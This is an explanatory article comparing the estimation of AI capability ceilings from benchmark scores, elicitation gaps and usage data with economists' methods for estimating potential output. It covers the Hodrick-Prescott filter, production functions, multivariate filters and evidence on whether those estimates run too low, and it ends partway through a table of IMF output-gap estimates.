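# Estimating the unobserved ceiling of AI capability from past benchmark scores, and whether the estimates run too low, as estimates of potential output may

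## What is a capability ceiling, and why can nobody observe it?

A capability ceiling is the best performance AI could reach on a task under some stated condition, such as "with any model that exists today". Regulators, companies and researchers plan around it, whether or not they use the term, because the most a system could do often matters more to them than what it did on a particular test. Nobody can measure the ceiling directly, so people infer it from past test scores.

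Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades. They use an economy's past output to estimate its potential output, the level of production it can sustain without inflation rising or falling. Some suspect that these estimates run too low, because weak past output lowers them. Estimates of what AI can do also rely on past performance, so they may be too low for the same reason.

### From a score to an ability

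A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A benchmark score summarizes the grades, usually as the percentage of tasks a model got right. For example, a model that answers 120 of 200 questions correctly scores 60. Evaluators must first decide which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to grade its answers. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, calls these decisions the "evaluation protocol". The same model may score differently on the same questions under a different protocol, so a score describes the model and the protocol together.

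People want to know the ability behind the score, but ability is a latent variable, which nobody can measure directly and researchers must infer from its effects. Psychologists have long had this difficulty with traits such as personality. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks, which measure abstract quantities indirectly, with rulers and scales, which measure quantities that have a definite metric.

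Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, set out two standard ways of making the inference. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is an error that averages to zero, so the average of repeated tests converges on θ. Item response theory, which underlies exams such as the SAT, models each question separately. In its simplest version, the probability of a right answer is σ(θ − b), where θ is now the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly.

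Both theories assume that errors are random, but Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption fails for AI. They add terms to the first equation for the phrasing of the question, the model's settings (such as how much randomness it uses in choosing words) and the context in which it works. A tester who always uses the same phrasing repeats the same error, so averaging over more tests does not remove it. To check this, they gave seven small open models eight tasks, in the original wording and in many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically different result, by as much as 15 percentage points, with no visible pattern in the direction of the difference.

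A ceiling is a maximum, which is harder to pin down than Jo and Wilson's true score, an average over the natural ways of putting a question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) comes closer to measuring a ceiling. It counts a question as within a model's "latent maximum capability" if the model gets at least one paraphrase right, and it reports a substantial gap between that figure and ordinary accuracy. But this measure also rewards lucky guesses. A program that guesses blindly among four options, with ten independent tries, will pick the right one at least once about 94% of the time. A maximum is useful only if it comes from a way of running the model that someone could choose without already knowing the answers.

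*Elicitation* is the work of bringing out what a trained model can do, through better prompts, tools such as a calculator or web browser, longer running time, or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). A model's *latent capability* is the best performance it could reach on a task with the best elicitation, even if nobody has found that elicitation yet. The *elicitation gap* is latent capability minus observed performance.

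Latent capability cannot be observed directly because it includes performance that nobody has yet found a way to elicit. The possible prompts, tools and training examples are endless, so nobody can try them all. A success is good evidence that a model can do something, barring luck and questions that leaked into its training data, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, since the next prompt might work. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes this geometrically, with elicitation enlarging an inner region of observed behaviour while the outer boundary stays uncertain. Scores are therefore evidence of the minimum a model can do, and estimating an upper limit requires a different kind of argument.

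Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. The same government guidance warns of overfitting, where testers adjust their methods to suit the quirks of particular test items, which raises the score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Four ceilings

People use "ceiling" for at least four different quantities, and an estimate of one can be badly wrong as an estimate of another. Suppose model A scores 60 on a test but could score 75 with the best elicitation, and a larger model, B, scores 70 but could score 82.

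The ceiling of one fixed model is its latent capability, which is 75 for A. "Fixed" means that the developers have finished training the model and only how it is used can change. Fine-tuning doesn't quite fit this definition, because enough of it teaches a model new abilities instead of bringing out those it already has, and there is no agreed line between the two.

The ceiling at a date is the highest latent capability among all models that exist on that date. In this example, the ceiling is 82, but the best score on record is only 70. An outsider who takes that record for the ceiling mistakes a score for latent capability and, if a laboratory has a stronger model that it has not released, also misses that model.

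The ceiling at a given training compute is the highest capability that anyone could attain by training a model with that much compute. A better training method, using the same compute that produced A, might have yielded a model capable of 79. Researchers approximate this ceiling with a *capability boundary*, a high quantile of benchmark scores among models trained with a given amount of compute, such as the score that only one such model in twenty beats. Whether the ceiling moves depends on what "could attain" means. If only known methods count, it rises quickly. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by about two thirds each year. If methods that nobody has yet invented also count, the ceiling is fixed and much harder to estimate.

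The maximum score of the test, 100, is the only one of these numbers that anyone can look up. It is a limit of the test itself. A kitchen scale that stops at five kilograms gives the same reading for anything heavier. Similarly, a test on which all the strong models score 97 or 98 no longer usefully separates them, and evaluators call it "saturated". *Measuring what Matters* (2025) observes that standard benchmarks now saturate quickly. When they do, the scores on a chart flatten, and a careless reader may mistake the flattening for a limit of AI.

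Two other measures help researchers measure capability beyond the top of any single test. A *capability index* is a single number for a model's capability, inferred from its scores on many benchmarks of differing difficulty, so that harder tests can still distinguish models when easier ones no longer do. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Both start from observed performance, so the problem of elicitation remains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis, also objects that existing ways of extracting capabilities from benchmark results, as an index does, do not properly separate a model's capability from its size.

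Each of these ceilings must also be defined for a particular task. A model may have a definite best score on a set of algebra questions without having a definite "mathematical ability", and whether the score is a good measure of the ability is a question of what psychologists call construct validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, and *The Benchmark Trap* reports that more than half had a contested definition of what they set out to measure, or no definition. So a claim about the ceiling of "reasoning" is unclear unless "reasoning" is clearly defined.

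### Potential output, and which way is down

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services an economy produces. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), defines potential GDP as the amount the economy could produce with labour and capital employed at their maximum sustainable rates. Because these rates are sustainable ones, actual output can exceed potential for a while, as when factories run extra shifts and people work overtime. *The Output Gap*, an introduction for general readers by Jahan and Mahmud, explains that prices begin to rise if output stays above potential for long. A model has no counterpart to overtime. Its latent capability is a true maximum, which no observed score can exceed except by luck.

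The *output gap* is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. Under this convention, which CBO (2015) uses, the gap is negative when the economy runs below potential. Jahan and Mahmud point out that economists can only estimate potential output, and therefore the gap. One common tool is a *trend filter*, a statistical procedure that splits a series into a smooth trend and deviations from it. Economists treat the trend as potential output. Some filters have a *zero-mean property*, meaning that their estimated deviations average to zero. Estimates are least reliable for the most recent period, which is usually the one policymakers care about. Economists therefore distinguish a *real-time estimate*, made with the data available at the time, from the revised estimate made years later.

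Suppose GDP is 98, true potential is 102, and economists estimate potential at 99. The true gap is (98 − 102) / 102, or about −3.9%, but the estimated gap is (98 − 99) / 99, or about −1.0%. The economy has considerable slack but looks nearly fully employed, so a central bank that trusts the estimate will see little reason to cut interest rates. Had economists estimated potential at 97, the estimated gap would have been about +1.0%, and the bank might have raised rates in a slump.

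The AI equivalent would be researchers estimating model A's latent capability at 65. Its true elicitation gap is 15 points (75 − 60), but they would estimate it at 5 (65 − 60).

| | Economy (GDP) | Model A (test score) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 98 | 60 |
| True ceiling | 102 | 75 |
| Estimated ceiling | 99 | 65 |
| True gap | −3.9% | 15 points |
| Estimated gap | −1.0% | 5 points |

The output gap and the elicitation gap have opposite signs, because economists subtract the ceiling from what they observe, while the elicitation gap is the ceiling minus what testers observe. An output gap of −1.0% is higher than one of −3.9%, so the economists' error could correctly be called an upward bias in the gap. Here, *downward bias* always means that estimates of the ceiling systematically tend to fall below the true ceiling. In both fields, this makes unused room look smaller than it is. One low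 estimate does not establish a bias. An estimator that misses by three points in either direction, about equally often, is noisy rather than biased, and noise needs a different remedy.

### Unelicited and unused

A second gap often goes by similar names. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* defined a "capability overhang" as the distance between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Its main evidence was that, among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. This comparison shows how customers differ in their use, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it does not accurately measure the true capability ceiling.

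In a related comparison in March 2026, Anthropic reported that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while its usage data covered 33%. The theoretical figure is based on ratings, published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023, of whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast. They rated the task of authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies as fully feasible. Anthropic thought this rating was right, but had never observed its model Claude doing the task. Better prompting would do little to change that. The obstacles Anthropic lists for such tasks include legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a human to check the work.

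Some economists describe this shortfall in terms of output gaps. Gad Levanon, in *Economic Outlook*, argues that AI has sharply raised potential GDP and left actual GDP far behind, though he says his notion of potential is broader than CBO's. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, while GDP grew moderately. They distinguish the sector's productive capacity from the economic value people have realised from it so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

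We can distinguish three levels: what a model could do, what testers have got it to do, and what people use it for. The elicitation gap is between the first two. Levanon's gap, and most of OpenAI's, is between the last two, and adoption closes it. The order is not strict, because users sometimes find abilities that testers missed. The gaps can also change independently. If testers had pushed a model to its limit but nobody used it, it would have no elicitation gap and a very large gap in use. So the difference between 94% and 33% is not evidence that estimates of the capability ceiling are too low.

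## How do economists infer potential output from past GDP?

The simplest way to estimate potential output is to draw a smooth line through past GDP. Official bodies now mostly use more elaborate methods. The European Commission and the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate it from labour, capital and productivity, while one International Monetary Fund (IMF) method adds evidence from inflation and unemployment. All of these methods still smooth past data at some stage.

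### A smooth line through GDP

The best-known trend filter is the Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter, which takes its name from the economists Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott. Its only input is a series for real GDP (GDP with the effects of price changes removed), usually in logarithms so that differences are roughly percentages. If y_t is GDP in quarter t and g_t is the trend, the filter picks the whole path of g that minimises

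Σ (y_t − g_t)² + λ Σ [(g_t − g_{t−1}) − (g_{t−1} − g_{t−2})]²

The first sum grows as the trend moves further from the data. The second grows as the trend's slope changes more from one quarter to the next, and λ sets the weight on these changes. If g is taken as potential output, the output gap is y − g.

As λ approaches zero, the penalty for bending the trend disappears, so the trend matches the data and the gap is always zero. As λ approaches infinity, the trend becomes the best-fitting straight line, and every departure from that line counts as a gap. The usual choice for quarterly data is λ = 1600. Hamilton (2016) explains in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* that Hodrick and Prescott chose this value because they believed a large quarterly change would be about 5% in the cyclical part of a series and about one eighth of 1% in the trend. The ratio is 40, and 40² is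 1600. The estimated gap therefore depends on a prior belief about how smoothly potential output grows.

The filter is least reliable at the end of the series, where there are no later data. If GDP dips and then recovers in the middle of the series, a trend that followed the dip would have to bend down and back up, and the penalty on changes of slope discourages that. If GDP dips at the end, a single downward bend brings the trend closer to the latest figures and adds little to the penalty. The formulas in Hamilton imply that, with λ = 1600 and a long series, a quarter's GDP has a weight of about 6% in the trend for that quarter if it falls in the middle, but about 20% if it is the latest.

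The effect grows as a slump continues. Suppose GDP has grown steadily for decades, then falls 4% below its old path and stays there. By the same formulas, after four quarters the filter's estimate of the trend is about 2.7% below the old path, so the estimated gap is only −1.3%. After two years the estimated gap is roughly zero, even though GDP is still 4% below its old path. If GDP had instead returned to its old path right after the fourth quarter, an economist running the filter many years later would estimate a gap of about −3.1% for that quarter.

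Hamilton shows the problem in American stock prices. With later data included, the HP trend is roughly flat through the 2000s, and the crash of 2008 looks like a temporary drop below it. With only the data available in early 2009, the trend itself falls, and this accounts for much of the crash. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) tests the filter on euro-area GDP and finds a milder problem. HP estimates based on the data available at the time were never very far from the final ones, but they converged on them too late to be reliable in real time.

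### Hamilton's objection and the replies

Hamilton rejects the HP filter partly because of the end-point problem and partly because, he argues, it creates cycles that are not in the data. His main example is a random walk, a series whose changes are unpredictable, as changes in stock prices nearly are. The filter turns such a series into smooth, highly predictable waves around a trend. When he applied it to stock prices and consumer spending, past cyclical values of each series appeared to predict later cyclical values of both, though the raw changes showed hardly any such pattern. The waves arise because the trend at each date depends on later data as well as earlier data, with weights that depend only on λ.

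His third objection is to the value of λ. The HP filter is the best linear estimator of the trend only under a statistical model in which the cycle and the changes in the trend's slope are both pure noise. Under that model, λ is the ratio of their variances, so economists can estimate it instead of assuming it. Hamilton found that the two variances were similar for a range of macroeconomic series, which implies a λ near 1 or lower. With λ = 1, the trend would barely differ from the data, so there would be almost no output gap.

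Hamilton instead proposes a regression that predicts each quarter's value from a constant and the four most recent values known two years earlier. The prediction is the trend and the prediction error is the cycle, so neither uses future data.

Moura (2022), in a comment also titled *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, replies that Hamilton's alternative has much the same faults. For a random walk, Hamilton's "cycle" is the sum of the last eight quarterly shocks. Neighbouring quarters share seven of these, so their cycles are strongly correlated whatever the economy is doing. In the stock-price and consumption data, the correlation between one quarter's cycle and the next was 0.89 and 0.90 with Hamilton's method, against 0.76 and 0.81 with the HP filter. The two-year horizon is also somewhat arbitrary, and a one-year horizon would produce much smaller cycles. Hodrick compared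 the methods on simulated data in 2020 and, according to Moura, found that Hamilton's did better for simple simulated economies and the HP filter did better for complex ones.

Moura's most damaging point against using Hamilton's method to estimate potential output is that its trend lags the data by two years. Estimated potential would therefore rise during most downturns and fall once a recovery was under way. This is a good reason not to switch to Hamilton's method, but the HP filter's end-point problem remains.

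A more basic limitation of both methods is that GDP is their only input. Arnold (2004), in the CBO paper *A Summary of Alternative Methods for Estimating Potential GDP*, argues that many filters estimate trend GDP rather than potential GDP, because nothing ties the line to the level of output at which inflation is stable. If an economy ran well below potential for the whole period, the line would still pass through the middle of the depressed figures.

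### Building potential from labour, capital and productivity

In July 2002, EU finance ministers endorsed a production function in place of the HP filter as their reference method, as the Economic Policy Committee's *EPC Report on Potential Output and Output Gaps* (2004) records. A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from given inputs. Sobiech Pellegrini (2025), in *Revising potential*, sets out the version that the Commission now applies to every member state:

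Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

Here Y is output, L is total hours worked and K is the capital stock (buildings, machines and other productive assets). The exponent on L means that 1% more hours yields about 0.65% more output. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers everything that affects output apart from the amounts of labour and capital. Nobody observes TFP, so economists calculate it as the part of output that L and K don't explain.

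To get potential output, the Commission replaces actual TFP and actual hours with estimates of their normal levels, then puts the pieces back into the formula. It builds potential hours from four components:

potential hours = working-age population × trend participation rate × (1 − NAWRU) × trend hours per worker

The participation rate is the share of people who have or want a job. The NAWRU, or non-accelerating wage rate of unemployment, is the unemployment rate at which wage growth stays constant.

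| Component | What the Commission uses for potential output |
|---|---|
| Capital stock | The actual figure |
| Working-age population | The actual figure |
| Participation rate | An HP trend, with λ = 10 because the data are annual |
| Hours per worker | An HP trend, also with λ = 10 |
| Unemployment rate | The NAWRU, from a Kalman filter that also uses labour costs |
| TFP | A trend from a Kalman filter that also uses data on how fully firms are using their capacity |

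A Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity one period at a time. It forecasts the quantity, compares the forecast with the new data, and moves the estimate part of the way towards what the data imply. It moves the estimate less when the data are noisier.

Suppose a country has 50 million people of working age, trend participation of 80%, a NAWRU of 5% and trend hours of 1,600 a year. Potential labour is then 60.8 billion hours. In a slump, participation slips to 79%, unemployment rises to 8% and hours fall to 1,580, so people work about 57.4 billion hours, or 5.6% less. With labour's exponent of 0.65, that lowers output by about 3.7%. If TFP is also 1% below its trend, the output gap is about −4.6%. Capital doesn't affect the gap, because the same figure goes into both actual and potential output.

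Now suppose that unemployment has been high for several years and the Kalman filter puts the NAWRU at 7% instead of 5%. With everything else unchanged, the output gap shrinks to about −3.3%. The accuracy of the production function estimate depends on the trends that go into it, and most of those come from filters.

The end-point problem also affects participation and hours. Before filtering the two series, the Commission extends them by five years with a statistical forecast, so that the latest actual figure is no longer the last one in the series. But the forecast is based on the same recent data. In 2020, governments paid firms to keep workers on shorter hours, and hours per worker dropped sharply. The Commission replaced the 2020 figure with the average of the years on either side so that a temporary drop would not distort the trend.

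Because TFP is a remainder, revisions to input data can also move projections in an unexpected direction. Sobiech Pellegrini found that when statisticians revised Polish employment and capital upwards, the method projected lower growth in potential output, even though more workers and machines should mean more capacity. With output unchanged, the higher inputs lowered measured TFP in the latest years, and the filter extended this lower TFP into the projected trend. This effect outweighed the direct benefit of the extra labour and capital.

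One remedy is to remove the effects of the business cycle from the components before smoothing them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, does this using indicators such as business surveys and investment rates, according to Bruegel's *The campaign against ‘nonsense’ output gaps* (2019). Two OECD economists suggested that this may be why the OECD's potential output series moved less with the cycle than those of the Commission and the IMF.

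The Commission's estimates underpin the budget paths it gives governments before they submit their medium-term fiscal plans, according to the Economic Policy Committee's page *Potential Output Working Group (POWG)*. The group was called the Output Gap Working Group until the EU's 2024 reform of its fiscal rules shifted the group's focus to potential output. The Commission also checks each country's estimated gap against what other cyclical indicators would predict. Sobiech Pellegrini reports that in autumn 2024, four countries' gaps were far enough from the prediction to count as borderline cases.

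CBO uses the same basic idea. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025) lists the main inputs as the potential labour force, the flow of services from the capital stock, and potential TFP in the nonfarm business sector. CBO (2026) defines potential TFP as output per unit of combined labour and capital, excluding the effects of the business cycle.

Excluding those effects is hard. Arnold describes how CBO did it in 2004, using a version of Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall below potential when unemployment rises above its normal rate. CBO estimated equations that related hours worked and TFP to the unemployment gap (actual unemployment minus the normal rate) and to straight-line time trends. It then calculated what hours and TFP would have been with a gap of zero. CBO let the trends change slope only at business-cycle peaks, and had to judge at which peaks they did. A trend estimated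 this way is less likely than an HP trend to bend during a recession, but slower to reflect a real change in growth. The method also requires an estimate of the normal unemployment rate, which Arnold notes few economists would claim to know to within a percentage point.

CBO's projections rely on the past more directly. Betz explains that the forecast for long-run TFP growth starts from a weighted average of TFP growth over the past 25 years. CBO then adjusts it for policies or economic changes that differ significantly from those of that period, such as a change in research spending. The average hardly reacts to one bad year, but without an adjustment it would also take a long time to reflect a lasting acceleration. In February 2026, CBO projected that potential GDP would grow by 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036.

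### Adding inflation and unemployment

GDP can fall for at least two reasons. The economy may have lost capacity, in which case potential has fallen too, or people may be spending less, in which case capacity is idle. Economists cannot tell which from GDP alone, since it falls by the same amount either way. Inflation can help, because idle capacity tends to slow price rises, while an equal fall in capacity and output does not. Rising inflation can also be a sign that output has exceeded its potential, which a high GDP figure alone cannot show.

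Potential output is defined partly by its link to inflation. *The Negative Mean Output Gap* (Aiyar and Voigts, 2019) traces the modern concept to Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, who argued in the late 1960s that wage growth is stable at only one rate of unemployment. The output gap is zero at that rate. Inflation is therefore evidence about potential output that does not depend on how smooth economists assume its path to be.

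The IMF's multivariate filter uses this evidence. The IMF's methods differ from country to country, so this filter is one tool among several. It takes three annual series, for output, inflation and unemployment, and looks for the path of potential output that best fits all three, given some assumed relationships among them. In simplified form, these are:

gap this year = φ × gap last year + shock

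change in inflation = β × gap + shock

unemployment − normal unemployment = −α × gap + shock

The second line is a Phillips curve, which links inflation to slack, and the third is Okun's law again. The first line describes how gaps fade. Aiyar and Voigts report that users of the filter typically start by assuming that φ is about 0.6. Without further shocks, a gap of −4% would then shrink to −2.4% after a year and −1.4% after two. Because of this pull towards zero, the filter nearly has the zero-mean property, which the HP filter has exactly.

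Suppose the GDP data alone suggest a gap of −1%, with a typical error of 1.5 points. Inflation has fallen by 0.9 points, and each point of gap usually changes inflation by 0.3 points, so inflation implies a gap of −3%. But inflation is erratic, so that estimate has a typical error of 2 points. If the two errors are independent, the best combined estimate weights each figure by one over its squared error, which gives a gap of about −1.7%. The fall in inflation therefore raises the estimate of potential, but by less than inflation alone would imply. Aiyar and Voigts tested the multivariate and HP filters on a simulated economy whose true gap they knew, and the multivariate filter came closer to that gap in deep slumps.

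Economists can also use later inflation to find errors in their estimates. Arnold recalls that in the late 1990s, nearly all initial estimates of American potential GDP implied that policy had to tighten to prevent higher inflation. The higher inflation never came, which was evidence that the economy could sustain more output than economists had estimated.

The signal is only as reliable as the link between slack and prices, which some economists doubt. Bruegel cites the economist Chris Dillow, who argues that firms short of capacity may find ways to become more productive instead of raising prices, and that strong demand may lead them to cut prices to win customers. Stephen Millard, another economist in the same review, points out that an open economy can bring in workers and other resources from abroad, so inflation need not start to rise at the limit of domestic supply.

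Inflation also moves for reasons that have little to do with slack. CBO expects the tariffs imposed in 2025 to keep American inflation elevated in 2026. It also expects unemployment to reach 4.6%, above the 4.2% that it considers normal. Someone who looked only at inflation might conclude that the economy was running above its potential, even though the higher unemployment suggests some slack. Economists can add oil prices, tariffs and other causes of inflation to the Phillips curve, but they then have to estimate how much each one contributes.

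## Are estimates of potential output too low?

Estimates of potential output based on past GDP may be off by a percentage point or two in any given year. Aiyar and Voigts, both at the IMF, argue that these estimates are too low on average, because the usual methods assume that output rises above potential as much as it falls below it, while in their view it falls further below. Other economists have found that the first estimates official bodies publish have often been too high. Both findings could be right, because they concern estimates made at different times.

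### Why output may fall further than it rises

The argument begins with pay, which employers raise readily but seldom cut. A consortium of 40 researchers studied wages in 16 countries and found very few workers whose pay had fallen and a large cluster whose pay had not changed. In the United States, the share of workers with frozen pay rose from 12% in 2006 to 16% in 2011, but the share with pay cuts hardly rose, even though unemployment was very high.

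Employment has to adjust if pay does not. Suppose prices usually rise by 2% a year, and wages need to fall by 1% relative to prices in a mild downturn. An employer can do that by raising pay by only 1%. In a deep recession, prices may stop rising and wages may need to fall by 3% relative to prices. That would require cutting pay by 3%, so many firms cut jobs or stop hiring instead.

When spending rises, firms compete for workers and wages rise faster than prices, which makes hiring more expensive and limits the boom. In Aiyar and Voigts's model, wages also rise relative to prices in a slump, because prices fall more easily than wages, and this gives firms a further reason not to hire. A fall in spending therefore lowers output by more than an equal rise in spending raises it. If rises and falls are equally common and equally large, output is below potential on average.

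### Why the estimated gaps average zero

Because of its zero-mean property, the HP filter can never show an average gap below zero. Aiyar and Voigts prove the property with matrix algebra, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose someone claims to have found the filter's best trend, g, but GDP is on average c above it. Now raise the whole trend by c. Its slope is the same as before in every quarter, so the penalty for changes of slope stays the same. With T quarters of data, the squared distances between GDP and the trend become

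Σ (y_t − g_t − c)² = Σ (y_t − g_t)² − Tc²

This is smaller than before unless c is zero, so the original trend cannot have been the best one.

The same argument applies to a straight line fitted through the data. Suppose an economy's potential output is 100 every year. Output is 100 for two years, drops to 96 in a recession, and then recovers to 98 and, a year later, to 100.

| Year | Potential | Output | True gap | Fitted line | Estimated gap |
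|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 99.2 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 96 | −4 | 98.8 | −2.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 98 | −2 | 98.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 98.4 | +1.6 |
| Average | 100 | 98.8 | −1.2 | 98.8 | 0 |

The estimate makes the recession look 1.2 points milder than it was. In the last year, output has only just returned to potential, but the estimated gap suggests a boom of 1.6 points. The line also slopes down by 0.2 a year, so extending it would produce a forecast of falling potential, even though true potential never changed.

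On average the line is 1.2 too low, which is the size of the average true gap. Any method that forces the average estimated gap to zero is off by the average true gap, so it is unbiased only if the true average is zero. If the true average is −1%, estimated potential is about 1% too low on average, and collecting more years of data does not help.

Other methods produce output gaps that average close to zero in practice. When Aiyar and Voigts applied the IMF's multivariate filter to G7 data, the gap averaged −0.08%. The European Commission's published gaps averaged −0.16%. A method that uses an independent estimate of the normal unemployment rate, as CBO's did in 2004, could give a clearly negative average.

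### Testing the filters on a simulated economy

Aiyar and Voigts simulated an economy with a standard model in which pay is costly to cut. They generated 400,000 quarters of data from random shocks that were as likely to be good as bad, then ran the same shocks through a version of the model with fully flexible prices and wages and took its output as true potential. The true output gap averaged about −1.0%. They then applied both filters to the simulated data.

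| Part of the simulation | True average gap | HP filter | Multivariate filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most turbulent tenth | −3.61% | −0.34% | −1.83% |
| Most turbulent quarter | −2.68% | −0.15% | −1.16% |
| Calmer half | −0.08% | +0.09% | +0.58% |
| All 400,000 quarters | −1.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the most turbulent tenth of periods, when output averaged over three years was furthest from its normal level, the HP filter missed nearly all of the gap and the multivariate filter missed about half. The multivariate filter's gaps also had to average zero, so capturing more of the gap in turbulent periods led it to show a false boom in calm ones. In recoveries, the HP gap turned positive more than a year before the true gap did.

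The HP filter's error in bad times comes from the average shortfall of about 1% and from the trend's tendency to bend towards output. The trend also bends towards output in booms, which makes estimated potential too high, so this second error would cancel out over time if booms and slumps were equal. Only the asymmetry between booms and slumps creates a lasting downward bias.

The size of the bias depends heavily on the model. With the model's original settings, the typical size of the output gap (its standard deviation) was only 0.55% of potential. Aiyar and Voigts thought this unrealistic and enlarged the shocks until the standard deviation reached 1.77%, the average in IMF estimates for the G7. Larger shocks make the asymmetry worse, so the −1.0% partly reflects this choice. The choice is also slightly awkward, because the IMF's estimates come from the kind of method that Aiyar and Voigts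 criticise.

In a 2022 revision, Aiyar and Voigts put the average output gap at about −0.5%. Part of the original shortfall had come from uncertainty. Rigid prices and wages make the economy more volatile, and people respond to volatility in ways that lower output by a constant amount. The revision removes this effect to isolate that of wages that are hard to cut. Even so, the multivariate filter still missed about a third of the gap in the deepest quarter of recessions, and its estimate of the gap turned positive about three years too early in recoveries.

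Other research also suggests caution about the exact size of the bias Aiyar and Voigts estimated, though its direction is better supported. In *Evaluating Macroeconomic Outcomes Under Asymmetries*, Bundick, Cairó and Petrosky-Nadeau (2025) studied economies with different asymmetries, such as a central bank that responds unequally to good and bad news. Average unemployment and inflation in their models could change significantly depending on whether households and firms allowed for future shocks.

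### Potential as a level that output falls below

The idea that output mostly falls short of potential predates the filters. Aiyar and Voigts point out that Arthur Okun, who did much to define potential output in 1962, thought of the gap as naturally negative, with employment sometimes below its full level but not above it.

Milton Friedman went further in 1964 and compared output to a taut string plucked in one direction only. AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes his description of output as "bumping along the ceiling of maximum feasible output" until a downturn plucks it down. Economists can test this "plucking model". If output always returns to the same ceiling, a deep recession should lead to a large recovery, but a large recovery should not lead to a deep recession.

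*A plucking model of business cycles* (Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) finds this pattern in American unemployment. A large rise in unemployment tends to precede a large fall, but the size of a fall does not help predict the size of the next rise. Unemployment also rises much faster in recessions than it falls in expansions. The paper reproduces both patterns in a model where, as in Aiyar and Voigts's, employers find it hard to cut pay. The unemployment data are good evidence that the business cycle is lopsided, and they do not depend on any estimate of potential output. They are weaker evidence about the level of potential output, because unemployment could follow the same pattern if that level were somewhat higher or lower.

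The output gap can average below zero without inflation falling indefinitely if inflation responds more to positive gaps than to negative ones. If the Phillips curve were a straight line, and a gap of −1% lowered inflation by 0.3 points a year, an average gap of −1% would lower inflation by 3 points every decade. But suppose a gap of +1% raises inflation by half a point, while it takes a gap of −2% to lower it by half a point. An economy that alternates between the two has stable inflation in the long run and an average gap of −0.5%. One reason to expect such an uneven response is that employers are reluctant to cut pay, which keeps firms' costs from falling much in a slump.

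### Official estimates follow temporary changes in output

Official bodies do not simply run an HP filter on GDP, so their estimates might avoid the filter's faults. *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate, 2018) examined how real-time estimates by the Federal Reserve, CBO, the IMF and the OECD changed after particular shocks to the economy.

An unexpected change in interest rates affects GDP only temporarily, so it should not change estimates of potential output. But the estimates gradually moved in the same direction as GDP. The same happened after changes in government spending. Changes in productivity should alter potential output quickly, but the estimates took several years to adjust. After oil price shocks, GDP fell persistently while the estimates rose.

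An HP filter applied to the GDP data available at each date reproduced all these responses almost exactly. The official methods contain much more economics than the filter, but here they seem to have behaved like a weighted average of recent growth. *Revisions of potential output estimates in the EU after the Great Recession* (2019) documents one consequence, the European Commission's substantial and persistent cuts to its estimates of potential after the recession of 2008–09. At first the Commission mainly lowered its estimates of trend productivity, and over the following years it gradually raised its estimates of normal unemployment.

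A method that follows temporary changes underestimates potential output after a slump and overestimates it after a boom. So Coibion and colleagues' result shows that estimates are likely to be too low when an economy has been weak for years, as many were after 2008, but it does not by itself show a lasting downward bias.

Coibion and colleagues estimated potential with a different technique, which Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah published in 1989. It separates shocks that affect GDP permanently from those whose effects fade, and counts only the permanent ones as changes in potential. On this measure, the shortfall of American output from potential grew by about 5 percentage points between early 2007 and early 2017. Other techniques gave increases of 5 to 10 points, while official estimates suggested that the shortfall had disappeared.

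These figures are uncertain too. In an earlier VoxEU column, the same three economists used Blanchard and Quah's technique and put American output almost 10 points below potential. The technique also measures only changes in the gap, so they needed a date when it was zero, and they thought it was probably close to zero in early 2007. If output was above potential then, the shortfall in 2017 was smaller than they estimated.

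### First estimates have often been too high

The main evidence against a downward bias comes from the IMF's own record. In *How Informative Are Real Time Output Gap Estimates in Europe?*, Kangur, Kirabaeva and colleagues (2019) compared the output gap the IMF published each autumn for the current year with its 2017 estimate for the same year. Voigts co-wrote the paper, which appeared a month after his paper with Aiyar.

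| Average gap, 1994–2017 | Estimated at the time | Estimated in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| France | −2.1% | −1.0% |
| Germany | −1.3% | −0.2% |
| Italy | −2.7% | −1.4% |
| Spain | −1.9% | −0.4% |
| United States | −1.2% | +0.1% |
| Japan | −3.1% | −1.6% |

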